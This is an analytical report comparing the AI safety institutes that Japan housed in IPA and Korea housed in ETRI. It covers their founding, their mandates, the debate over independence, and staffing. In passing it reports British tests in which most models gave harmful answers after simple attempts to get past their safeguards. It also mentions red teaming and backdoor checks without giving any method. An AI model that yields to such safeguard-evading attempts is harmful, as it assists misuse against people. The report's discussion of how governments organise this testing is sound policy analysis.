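# AI safety institutes inside existing IT agencies: Japan's in IPA and Korea's in ETRI

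## How Japan and Korea came to put AI safety institutes inside IPA and ETRI

An AI safety institute is a state body that tests advanced AI systems and studies their risks, usually without power to regulate the companies that build them. Britain opened the first one in November 2023. Japan and South Korea followed in 2024, and both put their institutes inside existing organizations. Japan's AI Safety Institute (J-AISI) opened on 14 February 2024 inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA), a public agency for IT security, skills and digital infrastructure under the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI). Korea's AI Safety Institute (K-AISI) opened on 27 November 2024 inside the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), a large state-funded laboratory under the Ministry of Science and ICT (MSIT).

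Neither institute is a separate legal entity. Each uses its host agency's legal personality, payroll and offices. Observers disagree about whether it was wise to start this way. Some value the ready-made administration, some fear for the institutes' independence, and others think mandate, law and political priority matter far more than which agency hosts an institute. Both institutes are still operating, and in October 2026 they held their first joint technical workshop, with 30 participants, as 春夏冬 reported in *日韓のAI安全機関が初の合同技術会合 2日間で30人、韓国側はマルチモーダル・レッドチーミングを紹介* (2026).

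### What the institutes are for, and how two summits spread them

The British institute, now called the AI Security Institute, was the model for later ones. It is a directorate of a ministry, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It describes its work as researching the capabilities and effects of advanced AI, and developing and testing ways to reduce the risks.

*해외 AI안전연구소 추진 현황과 시사점* (유, 노 and colleagues, 2024), a survey of foreign institutes for Korea's state software policy institute, describes tests from May 2024 in which staff at Britain's AI safety institute gave questions and tasks to five large language models, which they did not name. They scored whether each model complied with harmful requests, answered correctly and finished the task. Several models answered chemistry and biology questions about as well as people with doctorates, but the models struggled with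 cyber attack problems at university level. Some could carry out simple tasks without supervision, though not long ones, and most gave harmful answers after quite simple attempts to get around their safeguards.

Work like this requires people who can design tests, computers to run them on, and a developer's permission to examine a model, especially before release. Institutes of the British type cannot require developers to give that permission. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out that the British institute has no legal power to make companies share their models and relies on their goodwill. They count similar organisations in ten other countries, including Japan.

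The idea of a national AI safety institute spread through international summits. In November 2023 Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries and the European Union agreed to cooperate on measuring and testing the risks of AI. Britain used the summit to turn its task force on frontier AI (the most capable models of the day) into a permanent institute. The United States announced its own institute there and placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an old standards agency inside the Commerce Department. The British institute belonged to a ministry and the American one to an established technical agency, so Japan and Korea had no free-standing institute to copy when they chose where to put theirs.

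South Korea and Britain held the second summit in Seoul in May 2024. The leaders of ten countries and the European Union adopted the Seoul Declaration there, in which they backed efforts to set up AI safety institutes and promised to link them in a network. The Korean text, which 유 and colleagues reprint, does not specify what form these bodies should take. It mentions institutes, research programmes and other relevant organisations, including supervisory ones, and an annex encourages governments to create *or expand* public or government-supported institutions. A country could therefore meet the pledge by setting up a new unit in an existing agency.

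### IPA before 2024

Japan set up IPA in 1970, and it has been an incorporated administrative agency since 2004. This makes it separate from its ministry, METI, with its own president and staff. METI sets IPA's goals for several years at a time and judges whether IPA has met them. IPA has hundreds of employees.

IPA is best known for its work in computer security. It publishes guidance for companies and the public on current threats, and it receives reports of software flaws so that vendors can repair them. 유 and colleagues single out its security centre and its scheme for certifying the security of IT products. The certification scheme divides the work in a way that resembles what the government later wanted for AI. A manufacturer takes a product to an approved laboratory, the laboratory tests it against published criteria, and IPA checks the laboratory's work and issues the certificate.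 IPA's staff therefore work mostly on criteria, procedures and documents, while other organisations do much of the hands-on testing.

IPA also runs the national examinations for IT engineers, which make it familiar to people outside the security field. Its Digital Infrastructure Center, which would take in J-AISI, works on shared data standards and the design of digital systems that many organisations have to use together.

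Many of the people who work at IPA are on secondment from companies and ministries, which means they work there for a few years while remaining employees of the organization that sent them. Secondment is common in Japanese government. *Norms in New Technological Domains* (Ichikawa 2025), a paper on Japan's AI policy for a Washington think tank, describes the same dependence at the Cabinet Office, which draws up strategy for the whole government with staff on short transfers, mostly from METI and the communications ministry. According to Ichikawa, only these two ministries have any expertise in AI, and even theirs is limited. METI was therefore one of very few places in the government where a new AI body could find officials who knew the subject.

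METI has continued to give IPA new jobs. In October 2026, the METI minister announced that a team of white-hat hackers would start work at IPA within weeks, attacking systems to find their weak points, according to 日本時事新聞's *経産相、IPAにホワイトハッカーチームを11月中に設置へ AIで模擬攻撃し弱点探す* (2026).

### ETRI before 2024

Unlike IPA, ETRI is a government-funded research institute, a Korean legal form for bodies that the state finances but whose employees are not civil servants. It dates from 1976 and is much bigger than IPA. At the end of 2023 it had about 2,700 employees, including about 1,900 researchers, and a research budget of $560 million, according to *Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute*, a profile from the telecommunications trade fair MWC Barcelona.

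ETRI does applied research that Korean industry expects to be able to use. In the 1980s its engineers developed the digital telephone exchanges that let Korea expand its network without relying on imports, and in the 1990s they worked with manufacturers on the CDMA mobile phone system that Korean operators launched in 1996. Asia Economy's *Who Is the First Director of Korea's AI Safety Research Institute* puts ETRI's royalty income over three years at 101.2 billion won. ETRI has a division for commercialising technology alongside those for planning and administration. Its researchers are used to building things, patenting them and passing them on to firms, and MSIT, which oversees ETRI, is also responsible for promoting those firms.

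ETRI had also done a modest amount of work on AI safety before anyone proposed an institute. Its researchers spent more than five years on an international standard for testing AI systems, which ETRI presents as a first for Korea. K-AISI is only two years old, so most of that work must have come before it. *AGI 안전 및 거버넌스 관행(practice)에 관한 국내외 전문가 인식 비교* (정, 2024), from ETRI's policy research division, compared how Korean and foreign experts viewed steps a company might take to reduce the danger from artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people in all areas. These steps included testing models for dangerous capabilities and pausing the training of a model that looks unsafe.

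### Japan, December 2023 to February 2024

Japan chaired the G7 in 2023 and used the position to start the Hiroshima AI Process, a set of talks on common rules for advanced AI. The talks produced guiding principles and a code of conduct for developers in October, and the Bletchley summit followed in November. In December the G7 agreed on a wider policy framework, and Prime Minister Fumio Kishida announced that Japan would have an AI safety institute. These dates come from AISI Japan's *AI Safety Institute (AISI)*, a slide presentation from the institute's first months, and Ichikawa also places the announcement in the month after the summit. Ichikawa takes the quick response as a sign of Japan's interest in international standards for AI, and argues that the country's AI policy has generally aimed more at fitting in with other countries' rules than at reducing risks at home.

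The institute opened on 14 February 2024, about two months after Kishida's announcement. METI's *Launch of AI Safety Institute* (2024), a joint release with the Cabinet Office and IPA, gives it three main responsibilities:

- research into criteria and standards for evaluating AI safety
- examination of the methods for carrying out such evaluations
- cooperation with the British and American institutes and others like them

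METI marked the list as provisional. For the first director, the government picked an industry technologist rather than a career official or an academic. Akiko Murakami had joined IBM Japan in 1999 and later became chief digital officer of the insurer Sompo Japan.

J-AISI began without a statute of its own. Japan passed its AI law, the AI Promotion Act, only in May 2025, and until then the institute relied on an understanding between ministries and on IPA's existing powers. METI's release lists nine participating ministries and central offices, including the Cabinet Office, the police and the defence ministry.

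AISI Japan's slides describe a modest original role. The institute was to support the government with surveys, evaluation methods and standards, and to serve as a meeting point for industry and universities. The slides state that "AISI is not an R&D organization." Almost all the work planned for the first half-year was producing documents. Staff were to translate NIST's guide to managing AI risks into Japanese, then write a "crosswalk", a table that matches the guide's terms with those in Japan's guidelines for business. By August they were to have a procedure for red teaming, which means testing a system by trying to make it fail or misbehave. The timetable did not include running such tests on the newest models.

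J-AISI's narrow mandate may be a reason the government chose IPA at least as much as a result of that choice. IPA already wrote guidance and checked other people's test reports, but the government had other hosts to choose from. The same slides list four public research organisations with an interest in AI, among them the National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology, which also belongs to METI and has run an AI research centre since 2015. All four became partners of J-AISI, but none became its host. This suggests that the government wanted an office for standards and coordination and then housed it in an agency that does such work.

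J-AISI sits fairly low in IPA's organization chart. Murakami and two deputies lead the institute, and a council of ministries under the Cabinet Office considers the policy it follows. Its staff form a secretariat of five teams within IPA's Digital Infrastructure Center, whose director general is also the institute's secretary general. The strategy and planning team handles budgets, recruitment and publicity. The technology team handles surveys and red teaming, the framework team works on guidelines and possible forms of AI certification, the standards team follows the work of international standards bodies, and the security team studies AI and cybersecurity together. In 2024, the secretariat's staff therefore worked under both the institute's director, who had a seat at international meetings, and the center's head, who was their chief for everyday purposes.

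### Korea, May to November 2024

In Korea, the government named the host almost at once and worked out the details afterwards. A technology plan that President Yoon Suk-yeol unveiled in April 2024 had already included AI safety. On 21 May, Yoon opened the Seoul summit with a speech saying that Korea would set up an AI safety institute and join the network of such bodies, the first public mention of the plan. Asia Economy's *Korea to Launch AI Safety Research Institute Within the Year* cites an official in the presidential office as saying that the institute would be a national research institution, and that the government was still discussing where and how to set it up and how to fund it.

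On 22 May, a day after the president spoke, the science minister, Lee Jong-ho, told a press briefing after the ministers' session that the institute would open at ETRI, according to Daum News' *Korea to establish AI safety institute at ETRI* (2024). The ministry had either chosen ETRI before the president spoke or done so within a day of the speech. Either way, it chose ETRI before the government had publicly said exactly what the institute would do.

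At a press conference in late June, ETRI's president, Bang Seung-chan, named Ha Jung-woo, who ran AI research at the internet company Naver, as one candidate for director of the institute. By then the plan was to house the institute in Pangyo, a technology district just south of Seoul, rather than at ETRI's headquarters in Daejeon.

Officials meanwhile visited the institutes in Britain, the United States and Japan to study their roles. An advisory committee and then a preparatory committee turned the findings into a list of functions and an operating plan. In September 유 and colleagues published their survey of the foreign institutes and urged the government to define the Korean institute's functions and create a legal basis for bringing in talent and technology from the private sector. On 18 October MSIT presented the finished plan to the Information and Communication Strategy Committee,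 a 25-member body that includes the prime minister.

According to Asia Economy's *Government to Open AI Safety Research Institute in November*, K-AISI would have three research divisions, for policy, evaluation and technology, on the fourth floor of the Global R&D Center in Pangyo. Its goals were to improve the scientific understanding of AI safety, develop policy, and help Korean AI companies make their products safe. Its planned tasks included defining the risks and ways to evaluate them, building partnerships at home and abroad, and research and development to counter dangers such as deepfakes, which are convincing fake images, recordings or videos of real people.

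Unlike J-AISI, K-AISI does research and development. Korea had sent people to look at J-AISI, which had said it was not a research organisation, and then gave its own institute a technology division. ETRI, a laboratory with 1,900 researchers, is a natural place for one. ETRI was also chosen before the committees did their work, so it is reasonable to suspect that in Korea the host did shape the mandate. This is hard to prove, because a ministry that wanted laboratory research from the start would also have chosen ETRI.

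K-AISI opened on 27 November 2024, six months after Yoon's speech. Its director was Kim Myuhng-joo, a professor of information security at Seoul Women's University, rather than Ha. The Korea Times' *Korea's AI safety institute officially launches* (2024) reports that Kim described it as an organisation to help local companies reduce the risks that might hold them back abroad, "rather than working as a regulatory body". At the ceremony, 24 companies, universities and institutes, including Naver, Kakao and Seoul National University, joined a consortium to work together on research, policy and evaluation. Kim had come from a meeting of the international network in San Francisco, where one topic was whether Korean firms that complied with Korean AI law might get relief from European rules. The institute's brief covered both safety and export promotion from the first day, and both suit a ministry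 whose job is to promote the growth of Korean technology.

The Korea AI Safety Institute's later *AI Safety Policy* describes a broader range of work: policy research, responses to national security risks, a consulting service, assessments of the effects of AI technology, and an information system on AI safety.

The National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act, Korea's general law on AI, in December 2024, soon after the AI Safety Institute opened. The Act took effect in January 2026. Article 12 deals with the institute, according to the contents list from the Ministry of Science and ICT (2026), and the OECD describes the Act as the institute's legal basis. According to Stimson Center's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act*, the law called on the science minister to establish, designate or operate such a body. Because the institute already existed, the Act gave it a statutory basis.

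### A unit of ETRI, or an institute attached to it?

Korean sources describe K-AISI's status in two ways. The October plan describes a new organisation *within* ETRI. On the opening day, Asia Economy's *Kim Myung-joo, Inaugural Director, "Active International Cooperation"* called it an affiliate of ETRI and attributed a staff shortage to that arrangement. The Korean word translated as "affiliate" is *busol*, meaning "attached", which people often use loosely for any body inside a larger one.

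In the stricter sense, an attached institute is a recognised type of organisation in the Korean research system. It is legally part of its parent but has its own head, budget and recruitment, and day to day it can operate much like a separate institute. ETRI has had one since 2000, the National Security Research Institute, which works on cryptography and protecting government networks.

ETRI's organisation chart lists K-AISI among its own laboratories and divisions, between the ICT Strategy Research Laboratory and a department for aerospace semiconductors, whereas the National Security Research Institute is not on the list. Korea AI Safety Institute's *AISI Career* directs job applicants to ETRI's recruitment page. Under the founding plan, the core staff were ETRI personnel, working alongside people on loan from other institutions. On this evidence, "unit within ETRI" is the correct description,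 and *busol* is a loose one. The AI Basic Act gives the institute's function a basis in law, which is different from giving the institute legal personality.

As a unit of ETRI, K-AISI hires on ETRI's terms, spends money through ETRI's accounts and signs agreements in ETRI's name, and its director ranks with the heads of the other laboratories. The status of an attached institute would give it a separate budget and separate hiring without requiring a new corporation. J-AISI is even less separate from its host agency. K-AISI has its own line in ETRI's organization chart and its own floor in another city, whereas J-AISI's five teams belong to a single IPA center, whose chief is also the institute's secretary general.

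## The case for an existing agency, the case for independence, and the case that placement matters little

People who run, fund and criticise the two institutes disagree about how much it matters that neither is a separate body. When the institutes opened, officials in both countries presented the link to an existing agency as an advantage, or at least a good fit for an institute meant to help companies. Since late 2025, politicians in both countries have asked for institutes with more control over their hiring and money. Both sides may overestimate the importance of independence, because an institute with little money and no legal powers would struggle inside an agency or outside one.

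### Why the governments wanted an existing agency

The simplest argument for using an existing agency is that it can employ staff and sign contracts from the first day, as IPA could for J-AISI and ETRI could for K-AISI. A new incorporated administrative agency in Japan would first need its own act of parliament.

The governments also expected the host agencies to contribute knowledge and contacts. In its launch announcement, METI promised to draw on the knowledge and networks, in Japan and abroad, that it had built through IPA and the National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology. Kenji Hiramoto, who headed both J-AISI's secretariat and the IPA center that contains it, said at a July 2024 seminar that one reason for choosing IPA was its security center, according to *当日寄せられたご質問と回答* (2024), a record of questions and answers from the Japanese digital-policy foundation JIPDEC.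 The security center already covered AI in its surveys, and some of its staff also held posts in the institute. IPA had more than 600 specialists in related fields, according to AISI Japan (2025).

This argument depends on AI risk being close to what an IT security agency already knows. Hiramoto said at the same seminar that the risks of AI hardly differ from those of ordinary computer systems. He said much of the usual response would carry over, with some additions for problems specific to AI, such as whether a generated image can get past face recognition. He also said the institute had followed the literature on the danger of general-purpose AI running out of control, but had taken no concrete steps because it had to deal with the basics first.

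IPA was a sensible choice for an institute with those priorities, but it is less obviously right for the one the government now wants. In April 2026 the Cabinet Office's draft plan for strengthening J-AISI, *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）* (2026), proposed that the institute test frontier models for serious misuse, including help with making chemical and biological weapons. IPA's experience with software flaws and product certificates covers only part of that work.

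For Korea, the relevant expertise was a laboratory's. Daum News reported that the science minister, when announcing the choice of ETRI, said large language models could produce medical devices, chatbots and deepfakes, and that it was crucial to tell the good applications from the bad. Telling them apart takes engineers and equipment, and ETRI had both. ETRI also hoped to attract a leading scholar as director. Asia Economy linked this hope to a recent loosening of rules that made it easier for public research institutes to hire talented people.

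Both governments wanted their institutes to help companies and leave regulation to others. Hiramoto told the seminar that J-AISI was not expected to tell companies what to do. Ministries would issue any warnings under the laws for their own industries, and the institute would collect cases and add new risks to its checklists. Hiramoto's presentation *241205AI safety initiative in Japan* (December 2024) listed cooperating with private companies and publishing good practice among the institute's next tasks.

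Kim Myuhng-joo, K-AISI's director, made the same point at the opening in November 2024. "We will be a collaborative institution, not a regulatory agency," he told reporters, according to Asia Economy. Asia Business Daily's *Global Solidarity and Public-Private Cooperation Hub... 'AI Safety Research Institute' Opens* quotes his speech at the ceremony, in which he mentioned this help for companies and also promised to develop policies and technologies to assess and prevent AI risks.

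This mission leads easily to an argument for using an existing agency. An adviser needs companies to cooperate, whereas a regulator needs some distance from the companies it may have to punish. Companies already brought their products to IPA's certification scheme and licensed technology from ETRI. They also have less to fear from revealing a weakness to an adviser that cannot fine them. However, Kim did not choose ETRI, so his statements are good evidence of the institute's purpose but only indirect evidence that ETRI was the right place for it.

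AISI Japan's annual report, *AI セーフティ年次レポート 2025* (2026), argues that J-AISI has another advantage because, as part of the government, it can advance national policy on AI safety directly. It also notes that Britain's arrangement brings policy and technical decisions together in one place, whereas J-AISI takes instructions from the Cabinet Office and the ministries. J-AISI is therefore close to policymakers but does not make policy with them, so it gains rather less from its position than the British institute does.

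Most of these arguments are about starting an institute. They are good reasons to expect a quick opening and early cooperation from companies, but they include little about how a unit of thirty people inside a larger agency would grow to two hundred.

### Why critics want independence

Lee Jeong-heon, a Korean legislator from the Democratic Party on the National Assembly's science and communications committee, has made the clearest demand for independence. In September 2026 Lee published figures from MSIT and K-AISI showing that only six people at the institute run technical tests on AI models. *AI 위험 검증 강화하는 주요국…韓 안전 평가 인력 6명뿐* (김, 2026) reports Lee's conclusion that the institute's position under ETRI limits its ability to recruit experts and to evaluate models independently. Lee wants the National Assembly to amend the AI Basic Act to give K-AISI legal independence, its own budget and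 the power to appoint its own staff.

The figures show that K-AISI is small but not that ETRI is the reason, so the argument is incomplete without an explanation of how a host agency hinders an institute.

Placement inside an existing agency could plausibly make recruitment harder. People who can find dangerous capabilities in a frontier model are scarce, and AI companies pay them very well. The director of a unit inside ETRI has to offer them ETRI's pay and career ladder. On K-AISI's opening day, Asia Economy contrasted this with Britain, where salaries at the institute reportedly reached 200 million won a year. The way ETRI's researchers spend their time may also put candidates off. ETRI's current president, Park Se-woong, says that they spend just 37 percent of their working hours on research, according to 안 (2026), in *박세웅 ETRI 원장 "발전성 낮은 연구 줄이고, 피지컬 AI '지능'에 집중"(종합)*.

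K-AISI's judgement could be affected because its superiors have an interest in the results. MSIT promotes the companies whose products K-AISI may have to test, and ETRI earns money by licensing its technology. Park wants to raise this income from about 60 billion won a year to more than 100 billion, as 안 also reports. K-AISI could have to test a product that contains ETRI's technology, or publish a bad result about a company that MSIT is supporting. A director who depends on ETRI for next year's posts might soften the report without being asked. This is still only a possible problem, because Lee, in 김's account of the argument, gives no example of ETRI or the ministry interfering with an evaluation.

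How serious the risk is depends on what the institute does. Independence hardly matters when K-AISI privately advises a company on fixing its product, because the company gains nothing from a flattering report. It matters a great deal if governments use the institute's findings to decide whether a model may be sold. Kim now expects more of this second kind of work. In September 2026 he told 김 that evaluations were becoming important for deciding whether to control a model, and that people were looking to national institutes to provide them as objective bodies. The more K-AISI moves in this direction, the weaker the argument from Kim's opening speech becomes, because ties that are acceptable for an institute that helps companies would discredit one that judges their models.

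Japanese critics have asked for narrower changes. In December 2025, a subcommittee of the ruling Liberal Democratic Party made an urgent proposal on J-AISI, which the Cabinet Office (内閣府) reproduces. The subcommittee wanted AI developers worldwide to commission tests from J-AISI before releasing frontier models. To make that possible, it asked the government to let the institute hire experts from Japan and abroad on its own authority and pay them more than civil servants. It also asked for stable grants from the Cabinet Office and METI, and for the Cabinet Office to become one of the ministries in charge of the institute's work.

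The subcommittee therefore agreed with Lee about hiring and money, but it did not ask for J-AISI to leave IPA, and it wanted the center of government to have more control over the institute. Its members apparently thought IPA was too far from the prime minister, whereas Lee thinks K-AISI is too close to its superiors.

J-AISI's own account supports the subcommittee on several points. In its annual report, J-AISI says recruitment is difficult because AI specialists are scarce everywhere and public servants' pay is limited. It also complains about being a "virtual organisation", in which people from many bodies work together under one name without sharing an employer. They follow different rules for handling information and use different computer systems, and the layers of governance make it hard to respond quickly. This is better evidence than a politician's criticism because an institute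 has little to gain from admitting such problems in public.

Still, it is only partly evidence against IPA. Limits on public pay would also apply to a free-standing agency, unless parliament exempted it. Many of the layers come from above IPA. AISI Japan's *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート(AISI)概要と2024-25成果* (2026) counts 12 ministries and offices and five other organisations as participants, and METI and the Digital Agency both supervise IPA. A new agency with the same participants would be about as slow.

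The foreign examples also pose a problem for Lee's argument. Neither the British institute nor the American one has the legal independence that Lee wants for K-AISI. Yet the British institute has hired professors and former employees of Google and OpenAI, as 内閣府 notes, and in July 2026 the American one tested GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, for its usefulness in cyber attacks and for biological risks, according to 김. Lee could fairly reply that real control over pay and budgets is what counts, and that a ministry can give this control to a unit inside another body. But in that case better terms inside ETRI might solve the recruitment problem, and the case for a separate legal entity would rest on the independence of K-AISI's judgement.

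Separation also has a drawback, because a small institute would need its own accountants, lawyers and personnel officers. Even inside IPA, J-AISI needs extra administrators. When the Cabinet Office drew up a request for other ministries to second 13 people, it set aside three of the places for planning, accounts, contracts, personnel and similar work.

### Why placement might matter little

The view that money, legal powers and political priority decide the outcome wherever an institute is placed is an inference from several sources that each support part of it.

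In an April 2026 assessment, Japan's Cabinet Office (内閣府) said that J-AISI lacked the research capacity to build its own evaluation tools or carry out its own evaluations. The institute did not examine AI models for hidden backdoors or for attempts to steer people's opinions. Others had built some of the work it published. The National Institute of Informatics had built a dataset for making Japanese language models safer, and the electronics company NEC and others had built an automatic testing tool under contract. The Cabinet Office attributed these limits only to a shortage of staff and money, without blaming IPA, and concluded that J-AISI had produced only guides for companies as a result.

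The British and American institutes also sit inside larger bodies, and both have tested frontier models before release, so having a host agency does not make serious evaluation impossible. They differ from J-AISI and K-AISI in other ways, mainly in their budgets and their dealings with the companies that build the leading models.

Even the British institute depends on developers' goodwill for access to models. Moving K-AISI out of ETRI would not change what a developer in California is legally required to hand over. Korea's parliament could give the power to demand a model to a unit of ETRI as easily as to a new agency.

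Political priority is clearest in budgets. 박 (2026), in *AI 침해·해킹 지속되는데…안전 예산, 성능·인프라와 224배 격차*, reports that another Korean legislator, Lee Ju-hee, obtained MSIT figures showing plans to spend over 6 trillion won on AI performance and infrastructure and under 30 billion won on AI safety and trustworthiness. An independent K-AISI would have to draw on the same small safety budget. In Japan, attention from the top brought J-AISI more money while it stayed inside IPA. In December 2025 Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi told ministers to aim for an institute as large as Britain's, and the supplementary budget for that financial year gave J-AISI far more than it had ever had.

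The Cabinet Office's silence about IPA is weak evidence that IPA was harmless, because the Cabinet Office was not neutral. It was asking for more resources for J-AISI and was about to consider sharing in its supervision. It also had to work with METI, which would not have welcomed a statement that its agency was the problem.

One of the Cabinet Office's complaints also fits badly with its own explanation. It regretted that J-AISI merely used the results of Japan's national research institutes and had not become their command post. More money would help J-AISI do its own research, but a secretariat inside IPA would still need rank or a mandate to direct RIKEN, the country's best-known research institute, which belongs to a different ministry, and an institute inside a middle-sized agency has little rank.

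A government's priorities may also explain its choice of host. A cabinet that cares only moderately about AI safety will prefer a unit in an existing agency, which is cheap and quick to set up, and will then give it a small budget. The unit's later weakness would look like an effect of its placement, even if the cabinet's moderate interest caused both.

### What each case leads one to expect

Each argument has implications that the history of the two institutes can support or contradict. Proponents have not stated most of these implications, so the table lists what follows from the premises of each argument.

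| | If an existing agency is an advantage | If lack of independence is the problem | If money, law and priority decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | The host's staff fill the first posts within months, and its reputation attracts specialists | The institute relies on borrowed staff, and posts stay empty even when there is money for them | Staff numbers follow the budget and the pay rules, with no change of host |
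| Money | The institute starts cheaply by sharing offices and administration | Funds are small or tied to purposes that the host or ministry chose | Funds rise and fall with political attention |
| Decisions | Companies trust the institute's advice and use it | Findings that would embarrass the ministry or Korean and Japanese firms come out late, softened or not at all | The institute does what its mandate asks, and would do the same elsewhere |
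| Access to models | Companies open up because the institute cannot punish them | Developers hesitate to show unreleased models to a unit of an agency that promotes or competes with industry | Access depends on legal powers and on what the country can offer developers |
| Speed | The institute opens and publishes quickly | It opens quickly, then slows down as decisions pass through layers of approval | It is quick when leaders set deadlines and slow when they do not |

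Some of these expectations overlap, which limits what the evidence can prove. A quick opening supports the governments' case but does not contradict Lee Jeong-heon, who objects to K-AISI's current placement and can accept that ETRI helped it open. A small staff is consistent with both the complaint about independence and the complaint about money. Korea has kept K-AISI inside ETRI and has also given it little money, so staff numbers alone cannot show which of the two held it back.

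Japan offers a better test because the government has increased J-AISI's funding while keeping the institute in IPA. If J-AISI now fills its new posts with capable specialists and starts testing frontier models, it will be hard to argue that a host agency prevents either. If the money arrives but the posts stay empty or go to officials on loan, critics of the arrangement will have the stronger case, at least about control over hiring and pay.

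The Japanese and Korean governments gave their institutes different tasks, so differences in what the institutes produce may not be due to their host agencies. This makes comparing the two less useful for judging whether placement matters.

Independence of judgement is the hardest of all to test, because institutes do not announce that they have given in to pressure, and there is no record of an evaluation that nobody dared to begin. The best available signs are public ones: whether the institute has published a result that a domestic company or its own ministry disliked, and who has to approve its reports before publication.

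## Staffing: whom the institutes could hire, borrow and keep

People who work at J-AISI either have a contract with IPA or stay on the payroll of the ministry, company or laboratory that lent them. At K-AISI the employer is normally ETRI. This makes the institutes' staff harder to count, because a list of thirty names can include people who spend most of the week somewhere else.

### Contracts and loans at J-AISI

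In March 2026, IPA created a new type of contract for specialists at the institute. IPA's rule on specialist staff for J-AISI (2026) lets the agency hire people with advanced knowledge, experience and a strong record in AI for up to five years. IPA's president sets the length of each contract. The posts are senior, involve both doing and supervising work, and can be part-time. Specialists take orders from the IPA board member or department head responsible for the work, so on paper IPA both hires and manages J-AISI's experts.

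IPA made the rule less than eleven weeks after the Liberal Democratic Party's subcommittee called for more flexible hiring, which is quick for a public agency, and it did not need a new law to do so. This suggests that IPA could remove at least some of its internal obstacles by itself once politicians took an interest.

An August 2025 presentation by the Japan AI Safety Institute (2025) describes a secretariat with "many seconded personnel from government and private companies". Secondment suits people who want to try this work without giving up a career elsewhere. It also suits the ministries. The subcommittee wanted every ministry to send someone to J-AISI because AI touches all of their work and each needs its own AI safety experts. When a secondee returns to their ministry after two years, the institute loses expertise that the ministry keeps.

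The government's request for 13 more secondees gives a good idea of what borrowed officials do. From mid-February 2026, 内閣府 asked ministries for people at the level of assistant director or unit chief, who would arrive between April and July and stay for one or two years. Apart from the three administrators, the places were for:

- guidelines on evaluating AI in fields such as health care, robotics, finance and education, along with data quality and certification (five people)
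- AI security and national security (three people)
- work with foreign institutes (one person)
- a survey of how people use AI, including improper uses (one person)

Only the three security officials, at most, would do work close to testing a frontier model. The Cabinet Office expected J-AISI to hire engineers, mainly researchers, for technical work. This was realistic, since few ministries have people who could run such tests, but it means secondment can add many staff to J-AISI without greatly improving its ability to evaluate models.

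J-AISI's 31 staff in April 2026 included employees of IPA and RIKEN who held their J-AISI posts alongside their usual ones. The institute's *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026), the English version of its annual report, likewise includes part-time staff in its figure of about 30. The full-time equivalent is unknown but must be lower than 30.

Shared posts can still be valuable, because a RIKEN researcher who comes in one day a week may know more than anyone the institute could hire. But when a developer offers a model for testing shortly before release, the institute needs evaluators who are free at that moment, and a part-time researcher with a laboratory to run may not be.

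### What J-AISI can offer applicants

The Japan AI Safety Institute cannot compete on pay, so it has good reason to appeal to a sense of mission, as its December 2025 recruitment pamphlet does. The pamphlet says that developing new technology is exciting but that building the foundations for it is important work too, and it invites readers to join a voyage into the unknown.

J-AISI complains about limits on public pay, and job notices from one of its partners give an idea of them. The National Institute of Information and Communications Technology (NICT), a state laboratory, sought six AI security researchers with good publications and enough English to discuss technical matters for the financial year that ended in March 2026. NICT offered them 484,000 to 516,000 yen a month, or roughly 6 million yen a year in basic pay, and said the pay followed the civil service scale. In another notice,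 it offered 459,000 to 682,000 yen a month for someone to compare generative AI models and help design safety benchmarks. Jobs under both notices could last five years at most.

The best-paid person under the second notice would earn around 8 million yen in basic pay. The reported top salary at the British institute was worth about 21 million yen in late 2024, though comparing that with an ordinary post at NICT would be unfair. Even so, someone who can find dangerous capabilities in a frontier model could expect far more from an AI company than the notice offers.

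These notices show that NICT, another possible host for J-AISI, also ties its pay to the civil service, so J-AISI would probably have had a similar problem if the government had put it there. The notices are only for jobs at NICT and do not show what IPA pays.

### Who leads J-AISI, and their other jobs

In 2025, two of J-AISI's three leaders also had other jobs. Hiramoto, the secretary general, also ran a center at IPA. Murakami, the director, was also group chief data officer of Sompo Holdings and an executive officer at its insurance company, Sompo Japan.

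The third leader was a deputy director from the communications ministry, and that post changed hands quickly. Hideyuki Teraoka held it in May 2025, according to an earlier presentation by the Japan AI Safety Institute (2025). He had arrived in 2024 after working at the government's cybersecurity center. By August, he had been replaced by Suguru Nishimura, who had also worked on cybersecurity at the communications ministry.

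Murakami was still director on 1 July 2026 and still held both Sompo posts, according to the Japan AI Safety Institute's *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）について* (2026). Nishimura had replaced Hiramoto as secretary general, so the day-to-day running of the institute had passed from the head of an IPA center to a deputy director with a career in a different ministry. Hiramoto remained a deputy director, and Satoshi Sekine had joined as another.

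Appointing a director who keeps an industry job has some advantages. Murakami had run data projects at the kind of large company J-AISI's guides are meant for, and the government did not have to persuade a senior executive to leave the private sector. But the institute has to share its director's time with Sompo, which has its own interest in the rules on using AI. Sompo is an insurer and does not build frontier models, so the conflict is milder than it would be for a director from an AI developer. It would become more serious if J-AISI moved from writing guides to judging products that Sompo sells or uses.

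The July presentation also sets out a new structure of three groups, for strategy and planning, evaluation research, and safety verification. J-AISI previously had five teams in May 2025 and six by August, a lot for thirty people, some of them part-time. Two of the new groups have names that point to testing. 村上 (2026), in *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート 2026年度以降の活動の方向性について*, had told companies in March that J-AISI wanted to be able to evaluate AI by itself, as the British institute does, and to extend its work from language models to AI agents and robots. The new structure fits this plan, but the institute also needs new people to carry it out, because someone who writes good guidance on red teaming cannot necessarily attack a model, and testing a care robot requires different skills again.

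### Working for K-AISI through ETRI

K-AISI began with people who already worked at ETRI. Under an October 2024 plan reported by Asia Economy, it would open with ten ETRI staff and some secondees from other institutions, then add about 20 people starting in 2025. On opening day in November, Asia Business Daily reported eight people from ETRI. K-AISI planned to have 18 people by January 2025 and about 30 eventually.

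ETRI supplied the first staff without a recruitment campaign, as supporters of using an existing agency would expect. The eight people it sent were less than half a percent of its researchers. Few of the others would have been suitable, and many had projects they could not leave. But the plan asked for only ten people, so the institute started small mainly because the government chose that size, rather than because ETRI had no one else to send.

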